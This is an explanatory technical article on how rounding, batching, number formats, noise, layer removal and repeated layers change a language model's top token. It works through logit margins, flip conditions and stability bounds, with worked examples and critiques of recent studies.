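# Argmax flips and rank reshuffling as measures of answer stability in perturbed language models

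## Logits, top tokens and what it means to perturb a model

A language model takes text and scores every token that could come next. An argmax flip occurs when a disturbance inside the model changes which token scores highest while the input text stays the same. Rank reshuffling is any change in which tokens rank highest or in their order, with or without an argmax flip.

Both matter to anyone who expects a model to give the same answer twice. Felicio (2026) points out in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that systems that reuse stored outputs, or test a new version of a model against an old one, depend on how many token choices have changed. An auditor may need to replay a logged output exactly, and Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a replica running in a different number format may fail to reproduce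 it.

### From text to hidden states

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In the textbook's German example, "Trägheit" (inertia) splits into three tokens. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can score, usually has tens of thousands of entries and sometimes more than a hundred thousand.

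Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per vector, and larger models today use several thousand. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps.

The attention step compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, turns the similarity scores into weights, and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the current vector. In a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could still mean the chicken or the road, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, note that its vector might have aspects of both. The feedforward step is a small two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position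 separately.

Both steps work by addition. For a single position,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feedforward output,

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. This vector is the hidden state, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A disturbance at an early layer therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to cancel it, and it also alters the input of every layer above. *No Free Swap* (2026) gives an idea of how such effects build up. Deleting one layer from GPT-2-Medium, a 24-layer model, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by between 5.1% and 6.5%, depending on the layer. Deleting three layers together raised it by 22.3%, whereas the three separate increases add up to only 17%.

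The final top token emerges gradually across a model's layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained simple decoders that translate intermediate hidden states into token predictions, and applied them to eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions at which the final token already ranked first rose from 20% to 35%. The middle phase, on average 59% of the depth, narrowed the set of candidate tokens, and the last fifth converted the top candidate into a form that the output layer can use. Several candidates therefore coexist for much of the computation, so a disturbance in an intermediate layer could change which token finishes first.

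### From the last hidden state to an emitted token

The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the final hidden state h gives the logits, z = Wh, which are one raw score per token before conversion to probabilities. Because the multiplication is linear, adding a vector d to h adds Wd to the logits. Linearity also lets Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each logit as a sum of contributions from each attention component, each feedforward network and the original token vector.

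Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over the whole vocabulary:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model completing "So long and thanks for" gives logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 to "all", "the", "your" and "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

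A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text to get the next one. Many chat products instead sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which gives more varied text, but evaluations and regression tests often use greedy decoding to avoid that randomness. Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding deterministic because the same context and probabilities always yield the same string. On real hardware, however, the probabilities can differ slightly between runs that should be identical. If this changes a token, the new token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the two texts may have little in common from there on.

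### A five-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, A to E, with logits of 5.0, 4.4, 3.1, 2.0 and 0.5 at some position. The exponentials are about 148.4, 81.5, 22.2, 7.4 and 1.6, which add up to 261.1. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.57, 0.31, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01 (they add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding).

A is the top token, or argmax, and B is the runner-up. The margin is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's, here 0.6 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A margin of m nats means the top token is e^m times as probable as the runner-up. For 0.6 nats the factor is about 1.8, the ratio of 0.57 to 0.31.

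A perturbation is any change to the model's internal computation while the input text stays the same. Rewording the prompt does not count, since the model then has a different input to process. To see what a perturbation did, one compares a reference run, with the computation intact, and a perturbed run. A flip is a position where the two runs have different top tokens, and the entry rank is the rank that the new top token held in the reference run. Here are three perturbations of the same five logits:

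| Change to the logits | A | B | C | D | E | Order afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference run) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E | – |
| A −0.2, B +0.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E | No flip |
| A −0.4, B +0.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | B, A, C, D, E | Flip, entry rank 2 |
| A −0.5, D +2.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | D, A, B, C, E | Flip, entry rank 4 |

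Lowering A by 0.2 and raising B by 0.1 halves the margin, from 0.6 to 0.3, and reduces the probability of A from 0.57 to 0.50. Greedy decoding still emits A, so someone comparing only the output texts would see no difference, even though the logits are halfway to the point where B overtakes A.

When A's logit falls by 0.4 and B's rises by 0.3, B, the former runner-up, leads by 0.1 nats. The probabilities are now about 0.46 for B and 0.41 for A. The distribution as a whole has changed very little, since the same two tokens still hold most of the probability and have switched order.

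The rise of D differs from the swap with B because nearly all of the change comes from a token that the margin does not include. D was in fourth place in the reference run, with a probability of 0.03, and ends with 0.38, while the logit of A drops by only 0.5, barely more than in the swap. The logit of B does not change, but B falls from second place to third and its probability drops from 0.31 to 0.26, because D now takes a larger share of the total. A plain count of flips would record the swap with B and the rise of D as one flip each.

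A high probability in the reference run only partly indicates how easily such changes occur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence* that softmax can mask fragility because it measures a token's standing relative to its competitors, not how far the hidden state can move before the prediction changes. In their example, a hidden state yields "No", and a small shift leaves that answer unchanged, but a larger one turns it into "Yes". The size of the shift needed depends on the rows of W as well as on the logits. If two tokens have nearly identical rows, a disturbance changes both logits by almost the same amount, so the gap between them barely changes.

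### Where perturbations come from

Perturbations fall into three types. Unintended perturbations occur when rounding or batching (processing several requests together) makes the hardware carry out the same calculation slightly differently. Deliberate damage means injecting noise, compressing the model or removing layers. Added computation means running all or part of the network more than once before it outputs a token.

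A computer can get different results from the same sum because it stores each number with a limited count of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100; adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. In software for graphics processors, the order of additions depends partly on the shape of the batch, so the logits for one request can depend on how many other requests run beside it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a case in which a fixed prompt under greedy decoding produced the same text alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but different text from the 58th token on in a batch of eight identical prompts.

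Flips from batching tend to occur at near-ties. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32, and found 62 flips in 32,640 predictions. All 62 occurred where the margin was below 0.05, although only 4.3% of the predictions had margins that small. Disturbances of that size would have left A on top in the five-token example, where the margin was 0.6.

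Added computation can move a token to the top from much further down the ranking. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) modified a 27-billion-parameter model to make up to four passes through its layers for each token, each continuing from the internal state left by the previous one. At positions where an extra pass sharply reorganised the hidden state and changed the top token, the new top token had previously ranked as low as 50th.

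These family names describe the change made to the model, not its effect on the answers. Removing a layer, for example, doesn't necessarily damage the model. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, found that skipping some layers and repeating others, in a combination fitted to each input, could build a better model from the same pretrained parts.

### Instability or revision

A changed top token may reflect instability or revision. It reflects instability if any disturbance of similar size might have changed the answer, or if the change fades as the computation continues. It reflects revision if further computation relevant to the question led to a different answer that lasts.

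An argmax flip alone does not show whether two answers were nearly tied or the model corrected an error. Suppose that the text is an arithmetic problem, and that the logit for the token "12" falls by 0.4 while the logit for "13" rises by 0.3, which makes "13" the top token. Two different causes could produce exactly the same logits. If a change of number format caused the shift, the two answers were close to a tie and the choice between them depended on the machine. If the shift came from a second pass in which the network took account of a carried digit, "13" is a correction.

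Damage to a model can lift a token from deep in the ranking to first place, so the new top token's original rank doesn't show whether the model has reasoned afresh either. Felicio, who tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, also found flips in which a token from below second place overtook the leader, and they became more common as the disturbance grew. The harshest compression, which left two bits for each weight, flipped between 94% and 100% of the top tokens.

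Extra passes do not reliably improve answers. When Aviss gave every token four passes instead of one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 12 of the 89 wrong answers became right and 36 of the 109 right answers became wrong. Each of the 12 corrected answers is, on its own, weak evidence of revision, because the questions have four options and a model that switched at random from a wrong option to one of the other three would land on the right one a third of the time.

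## When a perturbation changes the top token

Whether a perturbation changes the top token depends on how far apart the logits were in the reference run and how much the perturbation moved them relative to one another.

### The exact condition

Let a be the top token in the reference run and z(v) the reference logit of any token v. Let s(v) be that token's shift, meaning its logit after the perturbation minus its logit before. A rival v finishes ahead of a when z(v) + s(v) is greater than z(a) + s(a). Rearranging gives

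s(v) − s(a) > z(a) − z(v).

The left-hand side is how much the rival's logit rises relative to the leader's, and the right-hand side is the leader's original margin over that rival. The top token changes if and only if at least one rival meets this condition. Du and colleagues prove this as a proposition and point out that it is only a rearrangement. It assumes that each run has a single highest logit, since in an exact tie the software's tie-breaking rule picks the token. If several rivals meet the condition, the one with the highest new logit becomes the top token.

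In the five-token example, A leads B, C, D and E by 0.6, 1.9, 3.0 and 4.5. If A falls by 0.2 and B rises by 0.1, B gains 0.3 on A, which is half the gap. If A falls by 0.4 and B rises by 0.3, B gains 0.7 and takes first place. If A falls by 0.5 and D rises by 2.8, D gains 3.3 and takes first place. In that case B gains only 0.5, because A fell, and stays behind A, so someone who checked only the runner-up would have predicted no flip.

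Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't affect whether a perturbation changes the top token, because the gaps between logits and the shifts from the perturbation grow in proportion. Du and colleagues tried this as a remedy for flips between number formats, and it had no effect. Whether a margin of 0.6 nats is safe therefore depends on the size of the shifts that a given perturbation produces.

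### A guarantee from the largest shift

The exact condition requires the logits from both runs, which already show whether the top token changed. A bound is more useful in advance, when we know only roughly how large the shifts can get. Let M be the largest absolute change in any logit. At worst, the top token's logit falls by M and a rival's rises by M, so no rival can gain more than 2M on the top token. No flip can occur if 2M is less than the margin, which is the initial gap between the top token and its closest rival.

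| Change to the logits | Largest shift M | 2M | Below the margin of 0.6? | Largest gain on A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A −0.2, B +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.3, by B | No flip |
| A −0.4, B +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No | 0.7, by B | B overtakes A |
| A −0.5, D +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | No | 3.3, by D | D overtakes A |

The bound guarantees that the smallest of these changes won't flip the top token. It gives no guarantee for the other two, and both do cause flips. However, a perturbation can exceed the bound without causing a flip. For example, raising all five logits by 0.5 makes 2M equal to 1.0, well above the margin, but leaves the order unchanged. Du and colleagues found the bound too conservative to serve as a practical warning, because the largest shift in a real vocabulary tends to belong to an outlying token that is rarely one of the top two.

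Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, used a tighter version. At each position, they took the 16 highest-ranked tokens and recorded the largest gain that any rival made on the top token. If that gain is no larger than the margin, none of those rivals can replace the top token. The gain can also exceed the margin without changing the top token. For example, if D alone rose by 1.0, its gain would exceed the margin of 0.6, but D would remain two nats behind A. Khan and R measured the gains that rounding produced at 5,253 positions in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The largest gain was 0.375 or less at 99% of positions, and the maximum across all positions was 1.375.

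The factor of two applies only to shifts in single logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty give the same worst-case argument, in which the top token's logit falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, and set their safety margin at twice the 99.9th percentile of the disturbance they measured. But they measured the change in the gap between the top two tokens, which already includes the movement of both. A margin above the 99.9th percentile itself would have been enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking, so their threshold is about twice as strict as the argument requires.

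### Disturbing the hidden state: the Token Constraint Bound

Many perturbations act before the output layer, so it helps to express the same condition in terms of the hidden state. Let w(v) be the row of the output matrix W that belongs to token v, also known as its output embedding. A disturbance d of the final hidden state shifts the logit of v by the dot product w(v)·d. The rival's gain on the leader is then (w(v) − w(a))·d, which cannot exceed the distance between the two embeddings multiplied by the length of d. For v to overtake a, the length of d must therefore be greater than

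(z(a) − z(v)) / ‖w(v) − w(a)‖.

The distance from the hidden state to the nearest flip is the smallest value, over all rival tokens, of the logit gap divided by the distance between the rival's output embedding and the top token's. With a gap of 0.6 and embeddings 2 units apart, a perturbation just over 0.3 long can flip the top token if it points in the right direction. If the embeddings are only 0.5 apart, the perturbation must be longer than 1.2.

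The Token Constraint Bound measures a related kind of stability. Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Beyond Confidence*, which the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lists as *How Stable is the Next Token?* It estimates how far the hidden state can move before the whole list of probabilities changes by more than a chosen tolerance ε:

δ = ε / √( Σ p(i)² ‖w(i) − μ‖² ), where μ = Σ p(j) w(j).

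Here μ is the average of all output embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities. A small disturbance d changes the probability of token i by about p(i) (w(i) − μ)·d, so the token's sensitivity is its probability times the distance of its embedding from μ. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. To a first approximation, the change in the list of probabilities (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most the denominator times the length of d. Setting this maximum equal to ε and solving for the length gives δ.

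Confidence depends only on the probabilities, whereas δ also depends on where the embeddings lie, so two positions with identical probabilities can have different bounds. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the hidden state and the probabilities fixed, so confidence stayed the same, and moved the embeddings of the ten strongest competitors either halfway towards the top token's embedding or the same distance away from it. On 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the embeddings moved closer and fell when they moved away, as the formula predicts.

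The bound can also be high when the answer is wrong. One test problem asks how many branches a man trimmed per tree, given his pay per branch, his total earnings and the number of trees. The model solved it with a bound of 8.2. When Liu and colleagues added the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week, accuracy fell from 100% to zero and the bound rose to 47. When they replaced the worked examples in the prompt with an instruction to use algebra, the answer was still wrong and the bound was about 49,450.

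A more serious limitation for predicting flips is that the bound concerns the probabilities as a whole, not the order of the top two. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and their embeddings are a distance D apart. An arbitrarily small disturbance can decide which token ranks first, yet the formula gives a bound of about 2.8ε/D, which may be large. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1.0 in all their experiments because they were interested in relative values. In the five-token example, swapping A and B changes the list of probabilities by only 0.21 on the same measure, well below that ε.

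The correlations Liu and colleagues report are consistent with this. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities and indicates how many tokens share most of the probability. The bound correlated at −0.40 with the margin, so positions with a higher bound tended to be closer to a flip. This is because when many tokens share the probability, each has little of it and its probability can change only slightly. On 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the correlation with the margin was 0.62 and the correlation with effective vocabulary size was only 0.08. The bound thus follows the margin mainly where margins are large and flips are rare. Liu and colleagues varied embeddings and prompts but did not inject disturbances of known size and count flips, so their results don't show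 how well the bound would predict flips.

### One model in two number formats

Du and colleagues studied top-token flips between BF16 and FP16, two formats that store each number in 16 bits. BF16 covers a wider range of values but has only 7 bits for the fraction, compared with 10 in FP16, so its rounding errors are eight times larger. The same published model may run in either format, depending on the serving software's settings.

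They gave both versions the same prompts on the same graphics processor, used greedy decoding for up to 256 tokens, and found the first position where the two texts differed. The preceding text is identical in both runs, so only the arithmetic can explain the difference. Their main model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and they drew 100 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and from HumanEval and MBPP (both Python programming). The texts diverged on 59 problems from GSM8K, 64 from HumanEval and 70 from MBPP. Across all the models and benchmarks they tested, the share of problems on which the texts diverged ranged from 49% to 100%. Repeated runs within one format were identical to the last bit, which rules out random variation between runs as the cause. Running both versions entirely in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, removed every difference.

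Du and colleagues report a median margin of about 0.00001 at the point of divergence for the 59 GSM8K prompts that diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched positions in the 41 that agreed. The margin was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 cases, so the median must actually be zero, and an appendix to the paper gives it as 0.0. Exact ties are common in BF16 because the format can represent so few values. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so logits of 12.01 and 12.02 both become 12.

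Rounding error, by contrast, was about the same whether or not the texts diverged. In a trace of TinyLlama's layers, the two formats' hidden states differed at the last layer by 1.02 units in diverging prompts and 1.14 in agreeing ones. A single logit typically shifted by 0.026 nats, which is far too little to close a gap of 5.9 but can easily break a tie.

The final top token also emerged later in diverging prompts. Du and colleagues applied the output layer to the intermediate hidden states to find the top token at each layer. One layer before the end, the final top token already ranked first in 90% of the agreeing prompts but in only 39% of the diverging ones. Up to that layer, the two formats almost always had the same top token. Their top tokens differed mainly at the output layer, and even there the same two tokens nearly always ranked in the top two, in either order.

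### Repairing the flips at the output layer

If rounding in the output layer causes such flips at near-ties, more precise arithmetic at those positions should remove them. Du and colleagues therefore recomputed the output layer in FP32 only when the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. The table gives the percentage of TinyLlama's outputs that were then identical in both formats.

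| Part computed in FP32 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 36 | 30 |
| Output layer for the top eight tokens, margin below 0.001 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Output layer for all tokens, margin below 0.001 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Output layer for all tokens, every step | 60 | 56 | 54 |
| Whole model, from weights stored in 16 bits | 88 | 88 | 89 |
| Whole model, from weights stored in 32 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |

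Correcting a handful of tokens worked as well as correcting the whole vocabulary of 32,000. In a further test, correcting just the top two gave the same agreement as correcting any larger number. This makes sense for small disturbances because TinyLlama's second and third tokens were typically about 0.5 nats apart, roughly twenty times the typical shift. Felicio explains the general reason in a proof that also connects flips to total variation, a distance between probability distributions. If random noise has size σ, the chance of a flip is proportional to σ, but the chance of a flip to a token ranked below second is proportional to σ², because two gaps have to be small at once. The argument doesn't cover large disturbances, and the test of the top two included only steps with margins below 0.001.

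Rounding the logits to multiples of 0.001 before choosing a token had no effect because the two formats had computed different numbers and rounding kept most of the difference. Extra precision sometimes reduced agreement. Recomputing the output layer at every step gave slightly worse results than doing so only at near-ties, and extending FP32 to the normalisation step just before the output layer lowered agreement on GSM8K from 63% to 44%. Du and colleagues explain that recomputation changes logits at safe positions, creating new points of divergence.

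The benefit varied widely between models. Agreement on GSM8K rose from 31% to 67% for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 51% to 59% for Mistral-7B. It stayed at zero for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where outputs for half of the prompts diverged within the first few tokens. The benefit also depended on hardware. For Qwen2.5-3B, the repair added 3 percentage points on one graphics processor and 20 on another.

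### How much the margin explains

Du and colleagues conclude that a flip depends on the margin relative to the shift between the top two tokens, not on how much error has built up in the layers below. The 29 TinyLlama prompts that diverged with margins of 0.001 or more seem at first to count against this. Du and colleagues attribute these divergences to error from earlier layers and describe the margins as "already decisive". In the other 30 prompts that diverged, the repair was triggered at the point of divergence and fixed 22 of them.

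That description is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The threshold of 0.001 is far below the typical shift of 0.026, so rounding can flip the top token even when the margin exceeds the threshold. They also report a mean margin of 0.015 at the first divergence. If 30 of the 59 margins were zero, the other 29 must have averaged about 0.03, which is roughly the distance between neighbouring BF16 values for logits from 4 to 8. The threshold probably caught the exact ties but was too low to catch the near-ties. If so, the 29 prompts support the idea that flips need small margins.

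Khan and R found a similar pattern when they compared ordinary BF16 decoding, one token per pass, with padded prompts, batches of four, and speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in a single pass. All 296 first divergences occurred at margins of 0.375 or less, although only 10.9% of positions had margins that small. They then made speculative decoding return to one token per pass whenever the margin was low. When this safeguard applied only to exact ties, 15 of 45 prompts still diverged, compared with 27 without it. With a threshold of 0.125, none of 100 prompts diverged.

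To save work, a language model keeps a cache of attention data for the tokens it has already processed, and speculative decoding writes slightly different numbers into it. Khan and R got full agreement only when they also rebuilt this cache one token at a time. When they left it as it was, 58 of 100 prompts diverged even with a threshold of 0.375, compared with 61 with no safeguard. Du and colleagues found a similar dependence on earlier steps. When they recomputed the diverging step from the text alone, without the earlier cache, only 34 of the 59 flips reappeared. The shift that changes the top token in a near-tie may therefore have built up over many tokens, so correcting the last calculation won't always undo it.

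In an experiment with 8-bit numbers, the repair's success depended on both the margin threshold and where the error arose. When Du and colleagues used the FP8 format for TinyLlama's output layer alone, the two versions agreed on 30% of prompts. The old threshold of 0.001 triggered the repair at only 3 of about 25,600 steps and did not improve agreement, because FP8 causes larger shifts and flips occur at larger margins. Raising the threshold to 0.25 brought agreement to 100%. When they converted every linear layer to FP8, agreement fell to 10%, and the repair added only one percentage point however high they set the threshold, because the hidden states already differed too much for a precise output layer to restore agreement.

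Du and colleagues also tested a rule modelled on the exact condition. It predicts a flip when the shifts of the two leading tokens differ by more than the smaller of the two runs' margins. It classified 88% of steps correctly for TinyLlama and 89% for Qwen2.5-3B, against base rates of 63% and 55%. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule can hardly miss a swap. When two tokens change places, the gap between them changes by the sum of the two margins, which is always larger than the smaller margin. A cruder rule based on the typical size of a shift scored 86% and 83%, so most of the accuracy comes from the margin. A version that took the direction of the shift into account scored only 57% and 59%. These low scores are odd, since the exact condition depends on direction. They may mean that the measured shifts did not always come from the same computation as the flips.

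A small margin is also far from enough to guarantee a flip. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching test, only 4.4% of the 1,405 positions with margins below 0.05 flipped. In 16-bit formats, the gap between the top two tokens didn't change at all in about half of all cases, and many of the other changes were too small to cause a flip or favoured the leading token. The margin therefore shows which positions a disturbance of a given size could flip, but not which of them will flip.

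In these studies, the margin distinguishes positions that flip from those that don't so well partly because the size of the rounding disturbance hardly varies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested factors including batch size, position in the text and the model's uncertainty, and found only modest effects on the disturbance. The exception was number format, with disturbances exactly eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16. If the disturbance is nearly constant, whether a position flips must depend mostly on its margin.

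With stronger perturbations, the size of the shifts also matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, found that storing the attention cache in 8 bits changed about 40% of tokens and that compressing the weights to 4 bits changed 42.8%. It suggests that the share of flipped tokens levels off once the shifts reach 1 to 3 nats, which it gives as the typical margin in mathematics and code, and that the level depends on the margins in the data rather than the type of damage. Two similar percentages are weak evidence of a general ceiling, and Felicio's harshest compression flipped nearly all top tokens. The exact condition also gives no reason to expect a ceiling near 40%, because larger shifts let tokens from further down the ranking overtake the leader.

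## Designing the comparison

Ordinary rounding produces disturbances of nearly constant size, so the margin largely determines which tokens can flip. An experimenter who deliberately disturbs a model chooses the size and kind of disturbance, the text given to both runs, and the conditions under which they run. A poor choice of any of these can change the flip rate by more than the effect under study does.

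### Choosing a perturbation

Activation noise adds random numbers to the vectors inside the network while it runs, without changing the weights. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed the output of every attention and feedforward step at the tokens of one sentence. They added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on zero) or applied dropout, which sets a random share p of the entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average the same.

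One study looked for a usable range of perturbation strengths in each of eight models. Below this range, a model could only guess which of two sentences contained the perturbation, and above it, the model began to fail simple questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. For Gaussian noise, the range ran from a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B and from 0.10 to 0.22 in Qwen3-32B. Noise of 0.05 is more than ten times the upper limit for Mistral but half the lower limit for Qwen. Comparing flip rates at the same absolute noise level therefore does little to show which model is more stable.

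Scaling the noise to the model's own hidden states partly solves this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses

h′ = h + α‖h‖u,

where u is a random direction of length 1. With α = 0.1, the hidden state moves by a tenth of its own length. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) instead sets the disturbance to 20% of the distance between the hidden states at neighbouring tokens. This suits models whose hidden states share a large common component, since such vectors can be long and still differ little from one another.

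Weight noise perturbs every weight with its own random number, which is multiplied by a strength σ and stays fixed for the whole run. The same altered network processes every prompt, so ten thousand positions from one noisy copy still represent a single draw of the noise, and a reliable flip rate requires several copies.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tests a linear approximation of how weight noise affects a model's output. For small changes, the logits shift by approximately σJε, where σ is the noise strength, ε is the list of random numbers and J contains the rate at which each logit responds to each weight. The paper compares the top-token flips this approximation predicts with those in noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct working on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. At the paper's usual strength of σ = 0.001, the approximation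 reproduced 89.7% of the flips. It reproduced 97.5% at a quarter of that strength, 47.2% at four times and 25.3% at six times.

Weak weight noise mostly just shifts the logits, roughly in proportion to the noise. Under stronger noise, more of the flips come from effects that this linear approximation leaves out, so results from weak noise don't extrapolate to strong noise.

Dufour and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better answers prove better internal computation. Gan and Isola had earlier made thousands of randomly perturbed copies of a model, kept those that did best on 200 sample problems, and combined their answers by voting. This outperformed the original model, and they attributed the gain to specialist models lying close to the original weights. Dufour and colleagues left the network unchanged and gave each copy its own fixed random offset for each token's logit. With the same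 selection and voting, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise. Since nothing inside the network had changed, the gain must have come from producing varied answers, selecting good copies and voting.

Removing a layer leaves its contribution out of the running sum, and swapping two layers changes the order of their contributions. The strength of these perturbations can be adjusted only in whole layers and depends on which layers the experimenter picks, although multiplying a layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 gives a graded version of removal. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

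In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring pairs in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic and made the model's predictions very uncertain. The middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping did less harm than deleting. Overall, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy.

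A model can be robust to perturbation and still change many of its top tokens. Lad and colleagues define relative accuracy as the share of positions where the altered and intact models have the same top token. If the reported range of 72% to 95% refers to this measure, the top token changed at 5% to 28% of positions.

Repeating layers causes damage for a different reason. The layers above the repeated block were trained on the hidden state after one round of updates, and further rounds push it beyond that point. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a few middle layers of trained models several times without further training. Six plain repetitions lowered average accuracy across 16 tasks by 17.7 percentage points, to 37.9%.

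Their alternative splits the update into smaller, damped steps. With K repetitions, each moves the hidden state x only 1/K of the way towards the block's output g(x):

x(k+1) = (1 − 1/K) x(k) + (1/K) g(x(k)).

Suppose one number in the hidden state is 10 and a normal pass through the block would raise it to 12. Two plain repetitions raise it to about 14, whereas two half-steps raise it to about 12. The half-step result can differ slightly from 12 because the block recalculates its update after the first half-step. In their main recipe, Chen and colleagues also mix in the output of one normal pass.

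Damping turned most of the losses into small gains. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose by 2.64 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3 points of the original and six got worse. Some gains reflect only a few answers. The 2.01-point gain on GPQA-Main, for example, amounts to nine of its 448 questions. The choice of layers also matters. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, damped repetition of four middle layers raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, but repeating all 28 layers lowered it by 27.73 points.

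Chen and colleagues justify damping by treating the layers as steps along a smooth curve, which smaller steps follow more closely. However, training fitted the later layers to the single large step, not to the curve. In their small demonstration network, the error was 0.015 for a normal pass, 0.36 for two half-steps (damped repetition) and 2.88 for two plain repetitions. Damped repetition is best seen as a mild perturbation that sometimes helps, so flips under it need the same controls as flips under noise.

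### A random control of equal size

A perturbation may put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often do this. They call the change harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant.

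Flips caused by dormant pathways are weak evidence about how stable an answer is in normal operation, and we can't identify them from the output alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that an intervention can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model never uses, and that in a real network we don't know which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

A random disturbance of equal size tests only whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used this control on 72 altered test items that a model got wrong, each with a clean counterpart. Shifting the hidden state halfway towards that of the clean counterpart corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random disturbances of the same length, with eight draws per item, corrected 2.78%, and random disturbances at right angles to the shift corrected 1.56%.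 The shift had an advantage because it pointed straight at a state known to work, but the control rules out size as the explanation.

Random disturbances have little effect because only a small part of their length lies along any given line. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/64 of the total, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. In the earlier example of two tokens with a gap of 0.6 and embeddings 2 units apart, a disturbance just over 0.3 long causes a flip if it points from the leading token's embedding toward the other's, but a random one of that length typically changes the gap by only about 0.009.

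Perturbations of equal length can therefore do unequal damage. For example, scaling the final hidden state has almost no effect if the next step normalises its length, whereas rotating it by the same distance can change the logits a great deal. For scaling, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) multiplies the hidden state h by 1 ± δ/‖h‖, which moves it by exactly δ. The formula requires δ to be smaller than the length of h. The paper says its experiments met this condition, but it also gives typical lengths of 15 to 25 and a maximum δ of 20. Shrinking a vector of length 15 by 20 would reverse its direction.

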